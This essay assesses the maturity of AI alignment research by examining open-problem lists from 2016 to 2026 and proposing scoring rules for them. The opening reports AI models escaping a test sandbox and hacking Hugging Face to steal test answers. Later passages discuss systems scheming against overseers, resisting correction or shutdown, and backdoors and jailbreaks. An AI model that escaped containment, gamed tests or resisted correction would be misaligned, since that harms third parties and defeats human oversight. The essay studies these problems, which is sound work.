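# Open-problem lists in AI alignment as a measure of the field's maturity

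## What open-problem lists are and why they are read as signs of maturity

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. Developers train a neural network on examples and rewards instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and the trained system may pursue something other than what they wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed computing environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the open internet. They then hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test answers. The incident appears to have alarmed people inside and outside the leading laboratories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

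*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent harm from AI systems, including company procedures and government standards, and "alignment" for the technical problem at its core. Researchers who write about unsolved problems often don't keep the two separate.

They do so in open-problem lists. An open-problem list is a published document whose main purpose is to name unsolved problems for others to work on. An early one, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, appeared in 2016, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of the later technical work back to its five entries:

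- negative side effects, meaning damage that a system does on the way to its goal
- reward hacking, or scoring well on the measure of success without doing the task
- scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work is too plentiful or too hard for people to check
- safe exploration, which is learning by trial and error without disastrous trials
- robustness to distributional shift, or behaving well in conditions unlike those of training

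The Hugging Face break-in, ten years later, is a fair example of reward hacking. Longer lists have followed, including *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which is about the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour.

### Lists, surveys and research plans

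A literature survey records work that people have already done. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series, draws on a year of papers and forum posts and arranges about 800 links to show who is working on what. A problem that nobody works on barely appears in such a survey, though it might well be first on an open-problem list. A survey can therefore list many methods without showing how many problems there are to solve.

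A laboratory's research plan covers the problems that it has chosen to work on. In a statement on independent alignment research, OpenAI says it puts much of its internal effort into methods that can keep pace as models grow more capable, and argues that large laboratories are well placed for work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. This is a sensible way to pick projects, and it means that most problems in such a plan will come with a described method that someone could try, because a company is unlikely to choose a problem without one.

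Funders' calls for proposals are borderline cases of open-problem lists. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, a 2025 request for proposals in technical AI safety, listed 21 research areas, with a star on the topics the funder most wanted to support and a dagger on those for which it would set a high bar. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a call for 2026, listed research questions and told applicants that they were not exhaustive. Such calls are meant to steer a year's applications, so they reflect what a funder wants to support as well as what researchers do not know. They do show that funders already use lists of research problems.

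### What maturity means

A field is mature to the extent that its researchers agree on what the problems are and what would count as solving them, and have methods that reliably make progress. An open-problem list offers some evidence on each of these. If several groups independently list the same problems, they probably agree on what the problems are. Entries often describe which methods people have tried and how much progress those methods made. Lists provide less evidence about what would count as a solution, and readers usually have to infer from the wording whether two specialists would accept the same result.

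The length of an open-problem list is very little evidence of a field's maturity. A list of twenty problems might come from a field whose researchers know precisely what they don't understand, or from one whose researchers have solved nothing. Mathematicians have worked from famous lists since David Hilbert presented his in 1900, and nobody takes those lists as proof that mathematics is immature.

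The three-part definition follows the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that most research in a mature field does not aim at major surprises. Researchers work within a paradigm, a set of past achievements that their community accepts as models for further work, and they take their problems from it. Kuhn called these problems puzzles and compared them to jigsaws and crosswords. A problem is a puzzle in this sense if it is assured of having a solution, whether or not it is important. A jigsaw made from pieces picked at random from two boxes might defeat anyone, so it cannot test skill. Kuhn said that urgent problems, such as finding a cure for cancer or securing a lasting peace, are often not puzzles because they may have no solution. A community with a paradigm mostly accepts problems that it can assume to be solvable. It rejects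 others as metaphysical, as belonging to another discipline, or as too much trouble. Kuhn thought this selection was one reason why mature sciences seem to advance so fast.

A puzzle also needs rules about what counts as solving it. A child who makes a pretty picture by scattering jigsaw pieces hasn't solved the jigsaw. Kuhn's historical example is the moon. Eighteenth-century scientists repeatedly failed to derive its observed motion from Newton's laws, and some suggested changing the law of gravitation at short distances. To Kuhn, that would have meant defining a new puzzle and leaving the old one unsolved. Their colleagues kept to the rules, and in 1750 one of them found how to apply Newton's laws successfully. An agreed test lets a field recognize that a problem is still open, as these scientists could throughout their years of failure.

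Before a field has its first paradigm, researchers lack this common ground. Kuhn described a period of "frequent and deep debates over legitimate methods, problems, and standards of solution", which tend to define rival schools and seldom produce agreement. His examples included seventeenth-century chemistry and early nineteenth-century geology. Later writers have used "pre-paradigmatic" for a field whose researchers do not yet agree on its basic concepts, problems and standards of solution.

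Kuhn noted that the same debates return just before and during scientific revolutions, in long-established fields, so such debates alone do not show that a field is immature. Scientists in a mature field share a stock of accepted solutions, but they do not need a written set of rules. Kuhn wrote that scientists could agree that Newton or Lavoisier had permanently solved a group of problems and still disagree about what made the solutions permanent.

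### Whether alignment is pre-paradigmatic

Many people who work on alignment call the field pre-paradigmatic. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page explaining the work of the research group Dovetail, applies the word both to alignment in general and to Dovetail's own speciality, agent foundations, which is the theoretical study of what agents and goals are. The page's reason is that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, though it also describes a cluster of problems on which they broadly agree.

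Alignment researchers may not even agree on what the problems are. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, treat alignment as a relation between two things and find three accounts in the literature of what those things are. Under "Task Reliability", a system is aligned if it does what we want, so any lapse in competence counts as misalignment. Under "Social Judiciousness", a system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Under "Takeover Avoidance", a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, and the fear is that a powerful future system will escape human control.

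These ideals can conflict. Reducing hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence, is progress on Task Reliability and may also help with misinformation. But a researcher worried about takeover might object to a method that does this, because a misaligned system that understood its own situation more accurately could scheme more effectively against its overseers. Jha and colleagues use definitions and examples to show that such conflicts are possible, but they don't measure how common they are. Because of this possibility, a count of solved problems depends on which idea of alignment the counter adopts. The definition at the start of this section uses the word "try", which excludes honest incompetence. It is therefore narrower than Task Reliability, but it still covers everyday failures unrelated to takeover.

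Navaie argues that agreed tests are unusually hard to establish in alignment. Most AI researchers need to show that a system can do something, and shared benchmarks let them compare results, but alignment researchers need to show that a system will not do something, even under conditions that no test contained. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed a 2026 open letter on the pace of AI development wrote in a personal comment that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

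Navaie also looked for outside checking in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. Nine seriously discussed their own limitations, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This is weak evidence, because Navaie was the only coder and the sample is so small that the result is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. The measure also puts new work at a disadvantage, because independent replications usually come after a paper is published, too late for it to cite them. Still, if outside checks were routine in the field, at least one of the ten papers would probably have cited one.

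Some of the alignment field's immaturity may come from frontier AI development as a whole, which Schmidt Sciences compares to "alchemy more than a mature science". If developers cannot explain why their systems behave as they do, alignment researchers have no such explanation to build on either.

The label "pre-paradigmatic" has critics. Kiasari (2025), in *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?*, points out that object-oriented, functional and procedural programming have coexisted for decades without one driving out the others. Strictly applied, Kuhn's criteria would make computing still pre-paradigmatic. Kiasari also argues that Kuhn's insistence on a single paradigm is circular, because Kuhn conceded that rival schools exist within the sciences but set them aside as rare and short-lived without saying how rare or how short. Other scholars hold that these styles of programming are traditions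 within one paradigm of computer science, which would weaken the example. It is still a useful warning that a field can produce a great deal that works while failing Kuhn's test.

Other researchers agree that alignment is pre-paradigmatic but dispute some colleagues' conclusion that people in such a field should put much of their effort into explaining their frameworks to one another. Kuhn held that a paradigm gains its status by solving a few problems that practitioners already regard as acute. On that reading, alignment will mature when one school gets a result that the other schools have to respect, regardless of how well anyone has explained a framework. The label is also coarse, because it covers both mechanistic interpretability, where many people can work side by side with the tools they have, and agent foundations, much of which is still a search for definitions. Assessing the field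 problem by problem avoids rating these two areas as equally mature.

### Why a funder or a government would want to know

Suppose a government offers a billion dollars and two years for a crash programme in alignment. If a method already works in part, teams can divide up the work of running it on larger models, finding the cases where it fails, and fixing it. But if nobody has described a method, a hundred new researchers would have no specific tasks to work on.

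The money can still pay for exploratory work by people with different ideas, which is OpenAI's argument for supporting independent researchers. One of those people may find an approach, but no one can say in advance how many grants or years a new idea will take. A funder facing mostly problems of this sort would do better to make many small grants than to fund one large programme. Even when an approach exists and looks promising on paper, it can use up a large budget and lead nowhere. So a funder needs to know both whether a method exists and whether anyone has made it work.

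Time raises the same issue, and it became a political issue in 2026. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in case society needs more time. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman, who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with three others. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which state legislators went further, calling on the companies to coordinate now, before their competition outpaces work on alignment and safety.

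In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, considers what researchers would do with the time gained by slowing AI development. Amodei argues that there was no good answer in 2023, because models were too weak to show the failures that matter, and studying them was like doing human psychology on bacteria. Amodei now regards current models as a rich source of evidence, and believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, disagrees about how much time is needed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response to the essay's sequel, Lifland holds that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI systems speed up the safety research.

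Amodei and Lifland both want AI development to slow, but they disagree about how far the field is from solving its problems. Amodei's point about better evidence does not settle this, since researchers could have many experiments to run and no idea which would lead to a solution. If most of the known problems already have a method that partly works, a pause for a year or two of concentrated effort is reasonable. If most have none, Lifland's estimate looks more accurate, and a government that secured a short pause might have little to show for it.

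How many of the problems the field lists have an approach, how many have one that works, and what would either number show about the field's maturity? No published study has counted these across the lists of 2021, 2024 and 2025. The scores below, which cover the 2021 and 2025 lists, are therefore an interpretation of their texts, and each needs a stated reason that others can dispute.

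## Choosing the lists

The number of open problems on a list depends on who chose them as well as on the state of the field. The 2021, 2024 and 2025 lists have different intended readers and different rules for choosing problems. A reader who compares their counts without allowing for this may mistake a difference in editorial policy for progress.

### Authors, sponsors and readers

Hendrycks, Carlini and two colleagues wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for researchers in machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. The four came from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. Two of them, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* five years earlier. The only funding the four acknowledged was two fellowships for Hendrycks.

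The paper was partly meant to recruit researchers. In comments for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Hendrycks argued that over a third of ML researchers should work on safety, and that the way to achieve this was to suggest problems a community could grow around. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that they had aimed the paper at academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). This probably affected which topics became separate entries. The 2021 paper gives about a sentence to power-seeking, the tendency of a system to gain more control than its task needs, under unintended consequences, while the later post, which considers the research in terms of existential risk, treats it as a separate problem.

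*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) is a survey about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It has 42 authors, most of them at universities and 16 of them in an advisory role, and its main text runs to about a hundred pages. In a forum post, Krueger and Anwar (2024) credited Anwar, then a second-year PhD student, with conceiving and leading the project. They wrote that the typical reader they had in mind was a first-year PhD student new to the subject, and that the survey does not focus on existential safety. Many academics had come to worry that useful research on LLMs takes resources only companies have, and Anwar and colleagues also wanted to show them a field where they could still contribute.

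Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy behind one of the calls for proposals described earlier, funded *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) and gave feedback at several stages. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, combined the views of 29 authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and smaller groups. Sharkey and colleagues warn that the list does not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author, so a problem's presence on it is weak evidence that all 29 take the problem seriously. They don't describe a typical reader, but they write mostly about what the field should prioritize, which is a question for people already in it and their funders. The list is still in use, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites it.

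These groups were not independent. Stephen Casper co-wrote both the 2024 survey and the 2025 list. Anwar and colleagues built on earlier lists, including the 2021 one, and thanked Hendrycks and Carlini for feedback. Hendrycks and colleagues presented their paper as a revised and expanded version of the 2016 list. When the same problem appears in both 2021 and 2024, it shows that one research community still considers it open, not that two separate groups identified it independently.

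### How the texts are built

Hendrycks and colleagues divide their subject into four areas. Robustness means withstanding hazards, monitoring means identifying them, and alignment means steering a system's objectives. Systemic safety covers the surroundings in which people use AI, such as computer security and the quality of government decisions. The paper calls these areas "four problems", but tables in its appendix break them into 12. The main text splits two of the 12 in half, which makes 14, and gives each a "Motivation" passage explaining why it matters and a "Directions" passage suggesting what researchers could do about it. Hidden model functionality, for instance, is split into backdoors (secret triggers that an attacker plants during training) and hazardous abilities that emerge without anyone intending them.

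The 2024 survey has 18 challenges in three categories. Seven concern the scientific understanding of LLMs, six concern the methods for developing and deploying them, and five are sociotechnical, meaning they involve society as much as software. For each challenge, Anwar and colleagues review earlier work, discuss where research might go next, and end with numbered questions, each meant to be about the size of a dissertation. The 214 questions are spread unevenly across the challenges. Governance is one of the 18 challenges but has 34 of the questions (16%), so counting by question gives it almost three times the weight that counting by challenge would.

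Sharkey and colleagues discuss their problems in running prose, without numbering them, and divide the text into methods and foundations, applications, and social questions. Some headings name an obstacle, such as the weak theoretical basis of current methods, and others name only a topic, such as how people might interact with a model's internals. The hardest passage to count is on sparse dictionary learning, a method that breaks a network's internal activity down into many simpler patterns, only a few of which are active at once. The passage has eight bold sub-headings, each stating a different limitation, so a reader might count eight problems or just one. Some newer lists need less interpretation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), for example, numbers its problems and labels them by type and by who should work on them.

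| | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | Sharkey and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 4, from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI | 42, mostly academics | 29, from companies, universities and smaller groups |
| Sponsor | None named | None named | Schmidt Sciences |
| Readers | ML researchers | Mainly junior researchers in ML and language processing | Not stated; in effect, the interpretability field and its funders |
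| Subject | Safety of ML systems | Safety and alignment of LLMs | One family of methods |
| Rule for admitting problems | Ready for research, and likely to get harder as AI advances | Foundational, not speculative, prime for research, relevant to current and forthcoming LLMs | In the way of the field's scientific and engineering goals |
| Divisions | 4 areas, 12 problems | 3 categories, 18 challenges, 214 questions | 3 parts, no numbered problems |
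| Text under each entry | "Motivation" and "Directions" | Earlier work, future research, numbered questions | Current methods and their shortcomings |

### What an admission rule does to a count

Hendrycks and colleagues offered problems "ready for research", with directions that people could start on or continue within a few years. Anwar and colleagues gave priority to challenges that are not speculative and are prime for research. These rules are sensible for a document meant to give newcomers something to do, but they tend to leave out problems that nobody knows how to start on. The number of such problems matters for judging the field's maturity.

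A small example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a field has 40 problems and researchers have described an approach, a method that someone could try, to 20 of them. The authors of a list include all 20 of these but only 5 of the 20 without an approach. Their list then has 25 problems and an approach share, the fraction of listed problems with any approach, of 80%. The true figure for the field is 50%. More generally, let *p* be the fraction of all the field's problems that have an approach. If authors admit a problem with an approach with probability *a*, and one without with probability *b*, the share to expect on the list is roughly

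*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The odds in the list equal the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*. In the example, *a* is 1 and *b* is a quarter, so even odds become four to one. Nobody knows *a* or *b* for any of the three lists, so nobody can correct a count exactly. But if *b* is smaller than *a*, as both rules suggest, the approach share will be higher in a list than in the field.

The lists' stated exclusions are some evidence for this. In their later post, which covers only problems suited to experimental ML research, Hendrycks and his co-author name four research directions in alignment. They leave out further problems, noting that "many have yet to be concretized". A problem that nobody has made concrete is unlikely to have a method anyone could try. Anwar and colleagues also leave out agent foundations and challenges they consider speculative.

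The filter still let through some problems that were hard to make progress on. Hendrycks and colleagues rated their 12 problems for tractability and gave two of them the lowest of three ratings, which meant that a large research effort would probably not be very fruitful yet, perhaps because of conceptual bottlenecks or because it needs much more capable AI. The two were unintended consequences and value clarification, which means working out what our values should be as new ethical questions arise. In the later post, the entry for what researchers are currently doing about value clarification is just "Nothing". The 2021 paper had nevertheless suggested first steps, such as building a system that could do well in a philosophy olympiad, so Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes called a problem "ready" when they could only suggest where to begin.

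Layout matters as well as selection. Every entry in the 2021 paper has a "Directions" passage, so a reader who counted any suggestion as an approach would get an approach share of 100%, even if the field had achieved nothing. The 2024 survey creates a similar difficulty because its questions are sized for dissertations, and a supervisor would rarely give a student a question that nobody could begin to answer. But a good dissertation may clarify a problem without finding a method for solving it, so a manageable question can belong to a challenge that has no approach.

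Some exclusions may lower the working share, the fraction of listed problems that are settled or have a partly working method. Anwar and colleagues also left out AI systems whose safety people could prove mathematically, an area with several described approaches. In their later post, Hendrycks and the co-author included only problems that people can work on without making AI more capable in general, a rule that could exclude problems with promising methods. All lists of open problems also omit what the field has already solved, which lowers the working share. Hendrycks and colleagues say they concentrated on unsolved problems. The age of a list also affects its share, since researchers have had five years to work on the 2021 problems and less than two on those of 2025.

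Sharkey and colleagues start from what interpretability researchers would like to be able to do, such as detecting dangerous reasoning inside a model or predicting its behaviour in new situations, and ask what stands in the way. They do not say that a problem had to be ready for research, and some of the problems they include are very basic. Researchers have no satisfactory definition of a "feature", the unit they are trying to find inside networks, and no clear way to judge the field's success. But many other entries are limitations of tools already in use, and researchers almost always have something to try on these. It is therefore hard to say whether the list overstates or understates how many of the field's problems have an approach.

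### A list that starts from superintelligence

In August 2023, the researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, published *A list of core AI safety problems* (davidad, 2023), which began as a tweet. Its 13 entries are obstacles that people would have to overcome to survive superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. One is that such a system could fool the people supervising it. Another is that a system with a goal has reason to resist correction or shutdown, which Dalrymple calls the anti-naturalness of corrigibility. He chose the entries without regard to whether a student could make progress on them within a few years.

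Some entries have no counterpart among the 12 problems of 2021 or the 18 challenges of 2024. One is that any process that could prevent an AI catastrophe may need dangerous capabilities. Another is that the plans involved may be too complex for people to understand. A third is that humans could not take part as equals if superintelligent systems negotiated a compromise between their values. A survey limited to relatively undisputed problems of language models would not include these entries.

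davidad proposes a solution for every entry, which gives the list a higher approach share than one might expect. The solutions all come from one research programme, Safeguarded AI, and are offered "if it turns out to be feasible". In rough outline, people write a mathematical model of the relevant parts of the world, with help from AI no smarter than they are, and specify what would count as a catastrophe. A superintelligent system in a sealed computing environment then searches for a plan for a limited task, together with a proof that the plan keeps the probability of catastrophe below a set bound. A separate program, itself proved correct, checks the proof, so people have to understand the specification but not the plan. A timer shuts the system down so that they can reconsider.

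Counted naively, this list also has an approach share of 100%, but that is weak evidence about the field because the author had a scheme to present. The 13 solutions are also far from independent, since many rely on the same mathematical proofs. A commenter on the post doubted that this kind of checking could work even in principle, because a realistic model of the world would have too many possible states. In reply, davidad maintained that sound bounds on probability are possible but did not expect existing methods to scale well, and agreed that building a suitable framework for modelling the world is "the hard part". Without that framework, several of the listed problems would all lose their proposed solution.

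Another commenter criticized the proposed solution to the last problem, how to make the outcome fair to everyone. Under the proposal, all the people affected bargain over the outcome, and if they fail to agree, one person chosen at random decides everything. The commenter pointed out that a few fanatics who wanted an AI to torture heretics could dominate the bargaining, because everyone else would concede a great deal to avoid the chance of a fanatic being chosen. The problem still has a described method after this objection, but the method is much less attractive, and a score that records only whether a method exists would not reflect that change.

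Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) also has a selection effect. It uses its 13 problems to classify current research, but calls them "noncanonical" and attributes them to one particular view of the field. Three of the entries are about "pivotal" processes, actions that would decisively prevent an AI catastrophe. Someone who expects safety to come from many gradual improvements would have no reason to list them. Other entries are closer to warnings than to research problems. One states that humanlike minds are not necessarily safe, gives Joseph Stalin as its only reference, and proposes not relying on humanlike minds for the most consequential work.

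### Which lists to compare

For a reader who wants to compare two broad lists, the 2021 list and the 2024 survey are the best pair. Both are meant to cover a whole field, and both have selection rules that favour problems people can start on. Approach shares for both would probably be too high, so a difference between them might be more informative than either figure alone. But Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about ML systems of all kinds, including self-driving cars and malware detectors, while Anwar and colleagues kept to language models and added topics such as employment and inequality. It is therefore safest to compare the problems that appear in both documents, which removes most of the difference in selection. Backdoors, for example, are covered in a passage of the 2021 paper and in a challenge in the 2024 survey that also includes data poisoning, the corruption of a model's training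 data.

The units should also be of similar size. The 12 problems of 2021 are roughly comparable with the 18 challenges of 2024, but not with the 214 questions. Readers interested only in alignment have just five of the 12 problems to work with. That is too few for a percentage to mean much, since a change in one score would move it by 20 percentage points. The definitions also differ. In the 2021 paper, alignment means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely, while Anwar and colleagues use the word in the narrower sense given earlier, with the developer's intentions as the standard.

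The 2025 list should be scored separately, and its score should not be averaged with the others. Suppose a reader finds 30 problems in it and pools them with the 12 from 2021 and the 18 from 2024. Half of the 60 problems would then be about mechanistic interpretability, although Anwar and colleagues devote only one of their 18 challenges to interpretability of any kind. If 27 of the 30 problems from 2025 had an approach and 18 of the other 30 did, the pooled share would be 75%, compared with 60% for the two broad lists alone. The field would look considerably more mature because one speciality had published a detailed account of its difficulties.

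There is another reason to keep the 2025 list separate, and better weighting would not address it. Overseeing a system more capable than its overseers is a problem whatever methods people use, but the high cost of sparse dictionary learning on large models matters only to those who want to use that technique, and would stop mattering if another kind of monitoring worked. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on interpretability had not yet outperformed alternatives that ignore a model's internals. They also cite a critic who argues that treating interpretability as the problem rules out other solutions to whatever people wanted it for. The list can show how far one well-staffed speciality has come, but researchers could solve most of it and still have no way to align a powerful system, or align one while leaving most of it unsolved.

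The list by davidad is more useful as a check on the others than as a fourth set of scores. If its more speculative entries are real problems, most of the difficulty would lie in problems that are missing from both the 2021 and 2024 lists, so a high approach share on those lists would be less reassuring.

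## Deciding what counts as a problem and as an approach

Anyone who scores a list has to decide what to count as one problem and what evidence a problem needs for each score. Either decision can change the result by tens of percentage points. It is best to make both before scoring, because a scorer who knows how each rule would affect the result may choose rules to get the result they prefer.

### What to count as one problem

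All three lists have nested headings, and a reader can stop counting at any level.

| | Broadest division | Middle division | Finest division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 list | 4 areas | 11 sections | 14 passages, each with its own motivation and directions |
| 2024 survey | 3 categories | 18 challenges | About 100 sub-challenges, or 214 questions |
| 2025 list | 3 parts | 12 sections | 26 lowest-level headings |

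The 2025 figures leave out two passages that only frame the discussion, such as one on why researchers need to reverse-engineer networks at all.

For the 2021 list, counts between 11 and 14 differ only in whether a few related pairs, such as backdoors and emergent hazardous abilities, count as one problem or two. Counting by area changes the result much more. Each of the four areas contains something a researcher could try, so the share with an approach is 100%, even if most of the problems within the areas have none.

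The 2024 survey's sub-challenges are spread as unevenly as its questions. Anwar and colleagues divide their interpretability challenge into 11 sub-challenges and their trustworthiness challenge into only four. Some sub-challenges are questions of fact, such as whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoned training data. Answering that question would be useful but would not protect any model.

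The 14 passages are therefore the best units for the 2021 list, and the 18 challenges would be the best for the 2024 survey. Readers need to recombine the split pairs to compare the 2021 scores with the tractability ratings that Hendrycks and colleagues gave their 12 problems.

The 26 headings from 2025 need some rewording before they can be used as units. A few already state a problem, such as the one about probes detecting correlations and not causes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise a concept in a network's internal activity. Other headings name only a method, like "Concept-based probes", or an ambition, like "microscope AI", which means learning about the world by studying what a network has learned. A scorer should first restate each heading as a one-sentence problem and drop any heading that can't be restated this way.

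Splitting a heading into several problems can also change the share of problems that have an approach. If the eight limitations in the passage on sparse dictionary learning are counted separately, instead of as one problem, the total rises from 26 to 33. If 13 of the original 26 had an approach, including that passage, and all eight limitations had one too, the share would rise from 50% to 61% even though nobody had learned anything new.

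### Five statuses

Each problem gets one of five statuses:

- no approach: nobody has described a method that someone could try
- proposed approach: someone has described a method, but nobody has tested it on the problem as stated
- partly working method: a tested method reduces the problem, with known failures remaining
- settled: specialists accept a solution or an answer
- ruled out: researchers have shown that the problem has no general solution, or have abandoned it as badly posed

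A description counts as an approach if it specifies what to build or change and gives some reason to think that success would reduce the problem. For emergent hazardous abilities, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest creating "techniques and tools to inspect models", which only restates the aim. They also suggest a testbed that screens models for particular abilities, such as running malicious user-supplied code. A team could start building that testbed, so the problem had at least a proposed approach in 2021.

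The scorer should mark value clarification as a borderline case of "no approach". One suggestion was a philosophy olympiad, but a system that did well in it would be good at philosophical argument and might still be unable to tell people which of their objectives are mistaken. Another was to train models on a stream of historical philosophy papers and have them predict each paper's influence, but influential philosophy may be wrong. Both projects are stand-ins for the problem, and a stand-in should count as an approach only if there is a reason to expect success on it to carry over to the problem itself. Neither suggestion passes this test, though a more lenient reader could reasonably count them as approaches.

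A method counts as partly working only if it has done better than doing nothing in a published test on the problem as stated, not an easier version. Much research on adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to fool a system, assumes that an attacker can make only tiny changes to an image. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, someone disguising malware has no reason to keep the changes small. A defence that has passed tests only against tiny changes is therefore still a proposed approach to the wider problem. The same applies to research on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without further training. Anwar and colleagues warn that findings from simple tasks such as linear regression may not transfer to real language models.

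Defences that work until attackers adapt are borderline cases. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues described defences as "struggling to keep pace with attacks", which could mean that they helped a little or that they were useless. It is fairest to test a defence against attackers who know about it. The defence partly works if they succeed less often, or need more effort, than they would without it.

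The wording of a problem can also decide its score. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* covers machine unlearning, a set of techniques for removing harmful abilities from a trained model. These techniques suppress the abilities in most situations, but a determined user can bring them back with clever prompts or a little retraining. Unlearning therefore partly solves the problem of keeping ordinary users from reaching a harmful ability, but it has mostly failed to solve the problem in the paper, which is how to make the removal last.

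A method that researchers have tested without success does not quite fit any of the five definitions. A problem with only such methods keeps the status "proposed approach", with a note, because researchers have seldom tested every version of an idea and there is usually something left to try. This rule makes the approach share higher than a stricter rule would.

A published solution is not enough to call a problem settled. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the four colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions match. About a century before anyone proved it, Alfred Kempe published a peer-reviewed proof that went unchallenged for years until someone found a flaw. A scorer in that period would have wrongly called the problem settled. New attacks or more capable models often expose flaws in alignment methods, so specialists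 should have had time to test a method against both before a scorer calls the problem settled.

One theorem comes close to ruling out a complete solution to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. Anwar and colleagues describe a proof that a fairly small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can approximate any continuous function given the right prompt. If real models had this property, safety training might never be able to block every jailbreak. But the proof relies on hand-crafted weights and unrealistically long prompts, and nobody knows whether ordinary training produces such a model, so preventing jailbreaks has not been ruled out. Even a proof about real models would rule out only complete prevention, and a method that made jailbreaks rarer or harder to carry out would still partly work.

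### The two ratios

For a list of *N* problems, the two ratios are

approach share = (proposed + partly working + settled) / *N*

working share = (partly working + settled) / *N*.

Problems that researchers have shown to have no solution stay in *N* but do not count towards either numerator. Showing this is a real result, so a scorer should report the number of such problems separately.

Suppose a list has 20 problems, of which five have no approach, eight have a proposed approach, six have a partly working method and one is ruled out. Its approach share is 70% and its working share is 30%. The gap of 40 percentage points comes from the eight problems whose proposed approaches have not yet passed a test. If another list had the same approach share but a working share of 65%, nearly all of its problems with an approach would have a partly working method.

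### Described, worked on, or working

The approach share depends on whether someone has described a method for a problem, and the working share depends on whether a method works. These facts are easy to confuse with each other and with whether people are working on the problem. Neither share measures how many people are doing so.

Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk [PAIS #5]*, keep these facts apart. For each problem, they describe what researchers are currently doing and, separately, what advanced research could look like. They also rate neglectedness (how little attention a problem gets) separately from tractability (how far more effort would help).

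The 2021 list illustrates the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues described several ways to use machine learning for computer security, such as detecting intruders and finding flaws in code, but noted that very little research had used deep learning for this purpose. By contrast, several research communities were working on anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a system was trained on, yet detectors for large images still could not reliably recognise random noise as unfamiliar.

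Widespread commercial use can also be a misleading sign of progress. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people judge a model's outputs, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) noted that RLHF had become the main way to prepare language models for release, but that models trained this way still revealed private information, stated falsehoods, flattered users and gave in to jailbreaks. Companies had good commercial reasons to use RLHF, but their use of it does not show how far it had reduced any of these problems.

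The text of a list and the works it cites are usually enough to show that someone has described a method for a problem. Showing that people are working on the problem requires a survey or a count of papers, and only a test can show that a method works. Scorers should also record the date of the evidence, because a problem listed in 2021 may have had no approach then but a partly working method by 2026. It is best to score an old list twice, once as of its publication and once with later results.

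### Existing ways of sorting problems

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* sorts problems by why they are open. Some lack scientific or technical consensus, such as how much access outside assessors need to a company's models. Others involve a conflict with established risk management. US aviation rules, for instance, limit the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger safeguards), which do not express how likely or severe any harm would be. Others remain open because organisations fail to implement what people already agree on. For example, many companies publish model documentation, but its content and quality vary widely.

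The April 2026 text has 39 labelled problems. Nineteen (49%) are conflicts with established risk management, 12 (31%) are failures of implementation, and eight (21%) reflect a lack of consensus. Five of these eight concern risk analysis, where companies estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. None of the ten planning problems reflects a lack of consensus. This suggests that the field's scientific disagreements are mostly about measurement, and that many of the other problems require adapting methods from other industries or getting companies to use them.

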